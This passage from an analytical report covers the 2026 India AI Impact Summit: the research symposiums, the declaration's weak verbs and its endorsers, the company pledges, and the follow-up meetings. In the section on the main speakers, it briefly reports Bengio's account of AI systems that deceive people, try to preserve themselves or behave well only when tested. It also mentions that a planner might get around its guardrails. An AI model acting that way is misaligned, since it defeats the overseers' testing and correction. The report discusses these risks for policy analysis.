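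The New Delhi organisers do not seem to have published a list of the 60 posters, so outsiders can't judge their methods or results. A preview in *Organiser* mentioned smart farming, renewable energy, digital education and health data, but didn't name any projects. Deep Learning Indaba published the titles and presenters of its posters, so an official who needs a flood warning system can look up Tinevimbo Musingadi, who presented a project on very short-term rainfall forecasts for flood warnings. The New Delhi symposium was supposed to connect researchers with governments, and publishing a similar list would have been an easy and obvious step.

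### What the main speakers argued

The technology minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, told the symposium that India's focus was "AI at the edge", according to Dataquest India's *India to champion edge AI solutions with real-world impact* (2026). The phrase normally refers to AI that runs on phones and other local devices, but Vaishnaw used it more loosely to mean AI that solves practical problems in health care, farming and business. He also asked the researchers for concrete ideas on making AI safe and beneficial.

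Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, said that artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can match people across all kinds of thinking, was "on the horizon". He thought AI systems still needed to learn continually, plan over long periods and perform more consistently. Mathrubhumi's *Hassabis cited opportunities for AI to advance science, medicine, drug discovery* (2026) reported that he pointed out during the summit that systems that could win gold medals at the International Mathematical Olympiad still sometimes got elementary maths wrong. He was describing the models of February 2026, and such limits can go out of date within months.

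His main example of AI in science was AlphaFold, DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins. About 3.3 million scientists have used its database, 180,000 of them in India, according to an automated summary of the day's video on Aktagon Signals, which is a weaker source than a transcript. The example illustrates the summit's argument about access, because Indian biologists could use the predictions without owning the computers that produced them. They still depended on a foreign company's decision to build the system and share the results.

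Wendy Hall, a computer scientist at the University of Southampton, wanted countries to base their AI strategies on their own priorities, languages and data. Hall, who had worked on linked documents before the World Wide Web existed, used the web's history as a warning, because ordinary people had filled it with free knowledge but a few companies had gained most of the power. She called for "AI metrology", the systematic measurement of AI systems, and for an industry to check them. According to the summary on Aktagon Signals, she also warned that women make up 40% of entry-level technology workers in India but a far smaller share of senior ones.

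Yoshua Bengio, who leads the international scientific report on AI risks, argued that AI's abilities were advancing faster than the methods for testing and controlling it. He described systems that deceive people or try to preserve themselves. Some also behave differently when they detect a test, which is a problem for the Trusted AI Commons because benchmarks are of limited use if a model behaves well only while being tested.

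Bengio blamed current training methods, in which models imitate human writing and then learn to pursue goals. He proposed a "Scientist AI" designed to explain why people write what they do and to make predictions without pursuing any particular outcome. People would decide how to act on the predictions. This would remove one motive for deception. However, companies and their customers want systems that carry out tasks, and someone could still give a very good predictor a goal.

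Yann LeCun, who heads the research company AMI Labs, agreed that imitating text was the wrong basis for advanced AI, but mainly because he thought it couldn't teach a system how the physical world works. According to Aktagon Signals, he compared all publicly available text, about 10¹⁴ bytes, with what a child sees in its first four years. Spread over those years at 11 waking hours a day, 10¹⁴ bytes is about 1.7 megabytes per second. The comparison shows how much information people get from sight, but it is only a rough guide to how much they learn from it, because much of what they see stays the same from one second to the next.

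LeCun wanted to build "world models", which predict how a situation will change after an action. His method predicts the important features of a scene and ignores unpredictable details. For example, a system watching a road might predict where a car will go but not how every leaf will move. It could then compare possible actions and choose one that reaches its goal within fixed safety limits.

Bengio and LeCun therefore disagreed about whether advanced AI should have goals. Bengio wanted to leave the goals to people, whereas LeCun wanted the system to pursue them within guardrails. LeCun's plan would produce more useful machines, but a system that plans well might also find a way around its guardrails, which is roughly what Bengio fears. A government persuaded by Bengio might restrict AI agents, while one persuaded by LeCun might focus on testing their safety limits.

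### Could the research have reached the working groups?

The working groups presented their outputs on the same day, so the talks and posters came too late to shape them.

| Date | Symposium | Working groups |
|---|---|---|
| 31 October 2025 | Submissions close | First online meetings begin the following week |
| December 2025 | Authors due to hear on the 15th | First full drafts still open to ideas |
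| January 2026 | Posters due on the 5th | Last five in-person meetings |
| 18 February 2026 | Talks and posters | Finished outputs presented |

The organisers could have used the papers earlier. All of them were already public when their authors submitted them, and by mid-December the organisers should have known which ones they considered best. They had time, for example, to send a paper on testing models in African languages to the safety group or one on smaller models to the resilience group. There is no public sign that they did.

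Some people had links to both the symposium and the working groups. Balaraman Ravindran, the Indian co-chair of the safety group, moderated Hassabis's keynote, according to AI Spectrum India's *Demis Hassabis highlights AI driven scientific discovery at research symposium*. A co-chair who does AI research can bring findings into a negotiation without any formal procedure, but only findings they already know about. This does little to help a student with a good poster.

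Researchers had better opportunities to contribute before February. More than 40 experts met in Abu Dhabi from 11 to 13 December 2025, while the working groups were still drafting, at an official pre-summit event sponsored by Microsoft. They produced a list of 12 research questions for the next decade and discussed their implications for policy and funding, according to *AI for the Global South* (2026), a report from MBZUAI, the Abu Dhabi AI university that hosted the event.

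The summit also gathered evidence through casebooks. For the farming casebook, IndiaAI worked with the state of Maharashtra and the World Bank to collect examples of AI systems that were already benefiting farmers, according to IANS's *5 research initiatives driving India AI Impact Summit 2026* (2025). This evidence was closer to what officials need than most conference papers would be, though probably less rigorous.

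The symposium could still influence later work, such as the network of AI for science institutions or the next summit in Switzerland, but only if someone writes down the researchers' proposals and passes them on. In October the organisers expected the symposium and the summit to produce a "collaborative roadmap", but they do not seem to have published one. Narayanan's description of the day as a chance to meet and share work was more accurate than Singh's description of it as a bridge.

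### The participatory AI symposium

The Participatory AI Research and Practice Symposium (PAIRS), which was independent of the government, also took place that Wednesday, at the India International Centre in New Delhi. Its subject was how people affected by AI can help decide what developers build and how institutions use it. The first edition accompanied the Paris summit in 2025, according to the Social Science Research Council's *PAIRS*, and an online African edition followed during the Kigali meeting.

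PAIRS had over 90 presentations, according to CoRE Stack, an Indian project that took part. The organisers wanted case studies as well as research, so a community group could contribute without a paper at a leading conference. Participants included campaigners who resist AI, academics who study public audits of AI, and a few people from industry (Deccan Herald's *Empty rhetoric of AI summits is failing the public* (2026)). Presenters' slides and other materials went online.

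Taru Jain of CoRE Stack presented Commons Connect, a tool that helps rural communities manage land and water. AI estimates how land cover, water supply and farming intensity have changed in an area. Residents compare the estimates with what they know and can challenge them before anyone decides what to do. The team chose not to let the AI give complete advice, and rarely mentions AI when explaining the app.

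The team reports from its field visits that residents came to understand their landscape better and that the process exposed caste inequalities in access to resources. These are the developers' own observations, without a comparison group, so they can't establish whether the tool improves harvests or water supplies. Having people who know the land correct uncertain AI estimates is still a practical way to deal with them.

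Liz Orembo and Kola Ijasan of the think tank Research ICT Africa were due to present a paper titled "Democratisation for who?" (Research ICT Africa, 2026). They argue that people need access to civic data for AI to give them more power. The session was about democratising AI resources, the only working group subject missing from the official symposium's list of topics. Other speakers criticised companies for presenting data labelling as public participation when it can be exploitative work.

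The co-chairs of PAIRS thought participation should continue after a system's launch. In *AI summit democratisation must mean power not just access*, Kapoor and Davies proposed repeated community testing in several languages and social audits, in which the public checks how a programme works in practice. These ideas would have helped the safety group, whose tools were mainly for officials and technical specialists. They would also take time and money, and the people who attend a public meeting may not represent everyone the system affects.

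PAIRS was more open than the official symposium, but money still limited who could come. Its organisers sought donations to help presenters travel to New Delhi. They also ran an online programme on 17 February, and the Cyril Shroff Centre for AI, Law and Regulation opened a room in the city for people to watch it.

PAIRS had no formal route into the working groups' outputs either, and the minister and the best-known researchers were at Bharat Mandapam. The two meetings might have complemented each other, but people had to choose which to attend in person. In July 2026, the organisers of PAIRS helped to run a booth on public participation at the AI for Good summit in Geneva, according to Connected by Data's *PAIRS*.

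## The New Delhi Declaration and the company commitments

Governments had nearly finished the text of the New Delhi Declaration eight days before the researchers met, so neither symposium could have changed it. The declaration covers the work of all seven groups in fewer than 1,000 words. Each group has a passage in which governments explain why its subject matters and then mention what the group produced.

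### A text finished before the leaders arrived

On 10 February the secretariat of the Council of the EU sent national delegates a draft with the same substance as the version India's Ministry of External Affairs (2026) later published. Negotiators afterwards made only minor edits. They corrected "complimentarily" to "complementarity" and "work to fostering" to "work to foster", switched one American spelling to a British one, added a comma and removed a blank for the number of countries. They also widened the heading of the list at the end to include international organisations as well as countries.

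The bargaining therefore happened earlier. The secretariat called the draft "revised", so at least one version preceded it. It already named nearly all the groups' outputs, and five of the groups had held their in-person meetings in January. Governments probably settled the wording around January or in the first days of February. Brazil must have lost its argument for mentioning the UN by then.

Traces of negotiation remain in the wording. Governments promise to build a shared understanding of AI "while respecting national sovereignty", and they describe open-source AI as helpful "where appropriate", so a government that distrusts open models can accept the sentence and do nothing. The word "voluntary" appears ten times. The governments call the playbook on AI infrastructure both a "knowledge output" and a "reference resource", apparently to make clear that it is not policy.

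The secretariat restricted the draft to officials, so the public did not see the text until 21 February, at least 11 days after governments had received it. TIME reported that during the summit the technology minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, said he expected at least 70 signatories and would release the final draft and the full list that Saturday. The wording had hardly changed since 10 February, so officials probably spent the extra time collecting signatures.

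António Guterres called for a global AI fund and President Lula argued for the UN. Both spoke more than a week after the draft went round, so their speeches could influence later meetings but not this declaration.

### What the verbs commit a government to

A government endorses the declaration just by letting India add its name to the list. Parliaments don't ratify it, courts can't enforce it, and nobody has the job of checking whether governments follow it. What they agreed to therefore depends on small differences in wording, above all the verb used for each output.

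| Working group | Output | What governments do |
|---|---|---|
| Democratizing AI Resources | Charter for the Democratic Diffusion of AI | "take note of" it |
| AI for Economic Growth and Social Good | Global AI Impact Commons | "take note of" it |
| Safe and Trusted AI | Trusted AI Commons and its guidance note | "recognize the development of" the Commons, "as well as" the note |
| Science | International Network of AI for Science Institutions | "take note of" it |
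| Inclusion for Social Empowerment | An unnamed platform for exchanging practices | "take note of the development of" it |
| Human Capital | Reskilling principles and workforce playbook | "take note of" both |
| Resilience, Innovation and Efficiency | Guiding principles on efficient AI | "recognize" that they "would guide us" |
| Resilience, Innovation and Efficiency | Playbook on AI infrastructure | "take note of" it |

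"Take note of" is the weakest phrase available. The UN General Assembly decided in 2001 that in its own texts the phrase expresses neither approval nor disapproval. The New Delhi text isn't a UN resolution, but most diplomats would read the phrase the same way. A government that takes note of the Charter hasn't endorsed it or promised to share any compute.

"Recognize" goes a little further, because a government that recognises something accepts that it is real or true. The difference is small for the Trusted AI Commons. Governments recognise its "development", so they accept that somebody is building it, but they don't promise to contribute tools or use the ones there.

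The efficiency principles are the only output that the endorsers describe as guidance for themselves, saying that the principles "would guide us". "Would" is softer than "will", and guidance isn't binding. But if a government later objected to any mention of efficient AI at a summit, others could fairly point out that it had accepted this sentence.

Governments did not use stronger verbs for the outputs, such as "welcomed" or "endorsed". They made only two general promises about their own future conduct, both vague enough to be hard to break. They "will work to foster shared understanding" of how AI could serve humanity, and they "remain committed to advancing our shared aspirations".

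Some summaries make the text sound firmer than it is. The Asia Group's *The Big Picture India's AI Trajectory from Consensus to Capability* (2026), a consultancy briefing, describes the Charter as "committing nations to expand affordable access" to AI resources. The verb in the text does not support this, and governments explicitly call the Charter "voluntary and non-binding".

### Ninety countries and two organisations

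The current list from India's Ministry of External Affairs has 92 names: 90 countries, the EU and the International Fund for Agricultural Development (IFAD), a UN agency that finances farming projects in poorer regions.

India announced 88 endorsements of the AI Impact Summit declaration on 21 February. Bangladesh then joined, and an early copy of the declaration lists 89 names. Costa Rica and Guatemala brought the total to 91, and Colombia was evidently the 92nd.

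Writers have often confused countries with organisations. Casovan counts 91 countries, the South Centre counts 92, and Global Government Forum's *Declaration on leveraging AI ‘for growth and good’ endorsed at global summit* (2026) counts 89 countries and the EU. Singh and colleagues at one point give 92 countries plus the EU and IFAD, which would make 94. These errors are small but affect comparisons. The Paris statement had 58 countries and two organisations, so the New Delhi total is about 50% larger.

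All 27 EU members endorsed the declaration, but only 12 African countries did. South Africa did not endorse it, and neither did Nigeria, the only one of the working groups' 14 partner countries missing from the list. Nigeria had helped to lead the group on inclusion and had endorsed the Trusted AI Commons, so it probably didn't oppose the summit's aims. It may not have completed the paperwork.

This weakens the claim that the declaration represents the Global South. India brought in many developing countries, including Bolivia, Ethiopia, Nepal and Senegal. But a much larger share of European countries than African ones supported the text, even though its main appeal was that a developing country had written the agenda. More governments can still join, and four have done so since February.

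### Washington, Beijing, Moscow and London on one text

New Delhi was the first summit in the series at which the United States, China, Russia and Britain all backed the main text. Russia was absent from the Bletchley Declaration, according to Singh and colleagues, and neither China nor Russia joined the Seoul Declaration. The United States and Britain did not sign the Paris statement. The countries that backed the New Delhi text also include both Russia and Ukraine, both Iran and Israel, and both the United States and Cuba.

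That is a diplomatic achievement with some practical value. The two countries with most of the world's AI computing power have accepted that access to AI resources is a proper subject for international discussion. The next host can start from that point instead of arguing for it again. The list also shows how little the declaration requires, because governments that agree on few other things could all accept it.

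The American endorsement needs the most explanation, because Michael Kratsios, the White House's science and technology adviser, told the summit that the United States "totally" rejects global governance of AI. Brookings' *Sovereignty, safety, and scale* (2026) suggests that Washington may be open to voluntary cooperation as long as it involves no binding rules or new international bodies. The paper points out that the declaration repeatedly uses the words "voluntary" and "non-binding".

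This is plausible, but a simpler explanation is that the declaration's support for wider adoption and "cross-border AI solutions" suited American efforts to sell AI abroad. The American delegation had come to New Delhi to promote exports of American chips, cloud services and models. It offered other countries financing for them and announced a Tech Corps within the Peace Corps to help put them to use. Kratsios presented this as a route to "strategic autonomy". The endorsement shows that the American government found the text harmless and perhaps useful, but it is weak evidence of anything more.

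The United States agreed on more specific cooperation with India directly. On 20 February, the day before India published the declaration, India joined Pax Silica, an American-led alliance that aims to reduce dependence on Chinese supply chains for chips and minerals. The two governments also announced a partnership in which they pledged regulation that favours growth over restriction, according to The Asia Group. In the same week, India won China's endorsement for the declaration. The Asia Group sees India as hedging, since India has also made separate mineral agreements with Argentina, Chile and Zambia.

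### The companies' two pledges

Vaishnaw announced the New Delhi Frontier AI Impact Commitments, which are voluntary promises by AI companies and separate from the declaration, on 19 February in front of Modi and other leaders. According to the transcript in Digital Watch's *Announcement of New Delhi Frontier AI Commitments* (2026), he spoke of two commitments but then counted four. There are only two, because the third and fourth were versions of the second.

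Thirteen companies signed, according to Singh and colleagues. The Asia Group names eleven of them, including seven foreign companies (Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) and four Indian developers (BharatGen, Gnani AI, Sarvam AI and Soket). None of the eleven is Chinese, although the Chinese government endorsed the declaration.

Under the first pledge, companies will study how people use their AI systems and publish anonymised, aggregated results to help governments understand how AI affects jobs, skills and productivity. A company might report, for instance, that 6% of its conversations in Kenya concern farming, without revealing who asked what. The companies promised to publish by the next summit, which gives them until June 2027. The deadline makes this pledge more specific than anything in the declaration, in which governments set themselves no deadlines.

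The data will have limits even if every company publishes on time. Each company can choose its own categories, countries and period, so a labour ministry may be unable to combine the results. Conversations can also show that people ask a chatbot to do their bookkeeping, but not whether employers then dismissed bookkeepers.

The second pledge is to strengthen tests of how well AI systems work in different languages and cultures, particularly those that existing tests neglect. The companies and governments are to develop "datasets, benchmarks, and expertise" together, while keeping "flexibility" over tools and methods, according to Global Government Forum. The summaries of this pledge mention no minimum number of languages. They also mention no duty to publish scores, so a company whose model did poorly in Yoruba, for example, could withhold the result.

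Bhatia, Wisniak and colleagues (2026), in *A Multilingual Paradigm for AI Created by All, for All*, still call the pledge "a massive step forward" and credit years of work by language researchers and civil society groups. They note that models perform very unevenly across the world's roughly 7,000 languages, and warn that the pledge could become a "box-checking exercise".

Their main concern is the quality of the tests. Many languages with millions of speakers appear in only one benchmark, according to Microsoft research they cite, and developers often produce tests by translating English ones. Tuberculosis, for example, is common in India but much rarer in most Western countries, so a health test translated from English into Hindi may leave out questions about it that Indian patients would ask. A model could score very well on that test and still give poor advice.

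Bhatia and colleagues give Samiksha as an example of a better method. Microsoft and the Collective Intelligence Project, a research group, built this set of tests with Indian community health workers, who could tell them which words patients use and how long an answer people want. Bhatia and colleagues also want outside researchers to be able to run tests without fear of legal threats from the companies, and the companies to publish detailed results regularly. Both are sensible additions. Publishing results would cost the least, and it would let a health ministry compare models before buying one.

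Companies are to report progress on their voluntary commitments through existing channels such as the Hiroshima AI Process, which is also voluntary and began with a G7 code of conduct for AI developers in 2023. The OECD's *Hiroshima AI Process Reporting Framework* (2026) gives organisations a common format for disclosing how they govern AI and manage its risks. The format wasn't designed for usage statistics or language scores, though a company could include them. The OECD was preparing a second version in March 2026, which would be a good opportunity to add a question about languages.

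### What a signatory has published

Anthropic's work gives the clearest idea of what the pledges could produce. For a brief on India, the company sampled about a million conversations with its chatbot Claude from around the world. India accounted for 5.8% of use, more than any country except the United States. But India has almost 18% of the world's population, so its use per person was about a third of the world average. The company found that Indian users relied heavily on Claude for professional work and that adoption was still concentrated.

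A government could use this kind of information. If most of the activity comes from a fairly small professional group, cheaper access alone may not bring in farmers or shopkeepers. But the conversations date from November 2025, three months before the pledge, and the report that covers them is the fourth in a series, so Anthropic was already publishing usage data.

Anthropic had also announced before the summit pledge that it had spent six months improving its training data in ten Indian languages, including Hindi and Urdu. It was also building tests on farming and law with the Indian data company Karya and the Collective Intelligence Project. Local experts help design these tests, which is close to what Bhatia and colleagues recommend.

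Neither example shows that the New Delhi pledge changed what a company did. The pledge may describe what some signatories were already doing. This is common with voluntary commitments and can still be useful, because it can put pressure on slower competitors. The better test is whether companies with no such record publish anything by June 2027, and whether any of them reports results that are bad for business.

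### Whether breadth cost the declaration its content

Critics say the summit got so many endorsements only because it asked for little. Nolan writes that governments called for equitable AI but avoided the concentration of computing power, data and expertise in a few countries and companies. Mark Brakel of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on AI risks, told Nolan that people had urgently discussed concerns ranging from child safety to loss of control "in the corridors", but that these "didn't make it to the official outcome". Amnesty International called the summit "largely irrelevant and ineffective at advancing binding rights protections", according to *Global AI Summit Shows Optimism*.

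The case for the voluntary approach is that more countries will join it and that it can lead to firmer commitments. The Asia Group argues that non-binding frameworks made it easier for very different countries to join. Casovan found the emphasis on cooperation at the GPAI council meeting a clear change of tone from 2025, and was struck by how many participants accepted that partnership could serve national interests. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist who has long warned about AI risks, told Nolan it was "a good sign" that the companies had made any commitments. He hopes they will lead to binding agreements between governments.

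The critics are right that the declaration is weak, but the need to satisfy many endorsers explains only part of this. India had already said in December 2025 that the summit would produce recommendations, not binding rules. Even the smaller groups, with only 21 to 25 endorsers each, chose voluntary texts for the Charter, the efficiency principles, the reskilling principles, the Trusted AI Commons and the inclusion alliance.

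The need for broad agreement better explains what governments left out. Some governments might have resisted the missing words, such as "safety" and "inclusive", and the others gave up little at the time by omitting them.

A text can also have results without being binding. The summit that produced the non-binding Bletchley Declaration also led to a scientific report on AI risks and encouraged several governments to set up testing institutes. Those governments had specific jobs to do and people to do them. The New Delhi text names no institution that must run the platforms, no review date and no budget. Governments could have added all of these without making the declaration a treaty, and I doubt that a promise to report back in a year would have deterred many of them.

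People who work on these summits have asked for something similar. At an online workshop in May 2026, more than 65 participants discussed how the next host could make commitments easier to check. According to Global Network Initiative's *Collective Stewardship* (2026), they proposed a public register listing an owner and timetable for each commitment, with reviews between summits and some independent monitoring. Participants from Asia asked whether anyone would track the existing commitments and carry them forward to Geneva. A register would need only a small staff and would quickly show which New Delhi platforms had stalled.

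### The UN dialogue of July 2026

The UN held its first Global Dialogue on AI Governance in Geneva in July 2026. The General Assembly had set the terms for the dialogue in August 2025, along with the terms for a scientific panel of 40 experts who assess the evidence on AI's risks and benefits. The Assembly approved the panel's members on 12 February 2026 by 117 votes to 2, with 2 abstentions. The panel later elected Yoshua Bengio and the Filipino journalist Maria Ressa as co-chairs.

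The endorsers of the New Delhi Declaration gave the UN no task, so governments had to raise the summit's outputs at the Dialogue themselves. In May the South Centre urged them to do so, arguing that the UN process was the most viable way to turn the summit's priorities into shared action. It was worried about the growing number of AI meetings with overlapping agendas, which small governments struggle to follow.

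The UN can offer wider participation. Several thousand people from more than 170 countries attended the Dialogue, according to La Télé's *Sommet mondial de l'IA à Genève* (2026), compared with the 90 countries on the New Delhi list. But the Dialogue is meant for discussing cooperation and sharing good practice, so moving the Charter or the Trusted AI Commons there would give them a larger audience without making them more binding.

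The New Delhi Declaration doesn't mention human rights, but they were more prominent in Geneva. The Swiss minister Albert Rösti, speaking for about 40 countries in the Freedom Online Coalition, wanted AI firmly anchored in human rights. He also warned of arbitrary surveillance, disinformation and weakened institutions.

### The Swiss summit of June 2027

The fifth summit in the series will take place on 21 and 22 June 2027, 16 months after New Delhi, at Palexpo, an exhibition centre in Geneva, according to the Swiss Federal Office of Communications' *Geneva AI Summit 2027* (2026). Its theme is "Bridging Innovation and Trust", and the Swiss government has set two priorities: AI as a driver of prosperity for all, and its "trustworthy, responsible and safe use". The first is close to India's agenda, while the second includes the word "safe", which governments dropped in New Delhi.

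The Swiss ministry for the environment, transport, energy and communications is leading the preparations, and the government has appointed Fabiola Gianotti, who ran the physics laboratory CERN until 2025, to coordinate them. The appointment will please those who want an international institution like CERN for testing AI, though the Swiss government hasn't announced plans for one. The government expects the main event to cost about 6 million Swiss francs and won't let sponsors influence the agenda, according to the Swiss Federal Council's *Federal Council sets out strategic direction for the Geneva AI Summit 2027* (2026). Governments, companies, researchers and civil society groups can take part in preparatory events and consultations called "Road to Geneva".

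It is less clear what will happen to the Indian outputs. At the May workshop, Swiss officials said they wanted continuity with the earlier summits and were considering how to give the series a more permanent structure without duplicating the UN's work. The August announcements set out the new theme and priorities but don't mention the Charter, either commons or the seven working groups. Switzerland co-chaired the inclusion group, so it is at least familiar with that group's work.

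Some Swiss politicians want firmer results. Andrey (2026), a member of the Swiss parliament, argued in the column *Parldigi direkt* on 25 November that the summit must not end with just a nice group photo. The United Arab Emirates (UAE) may host the summit after Switzerland's. Digital Watch's *Geneva to host 2027 global AI summit* (2026) reported in February that the UAE was set to host the 2028 summit, but in May the Swiss officials said only that the UAE and Japan had expressed interest in hosting future summits.
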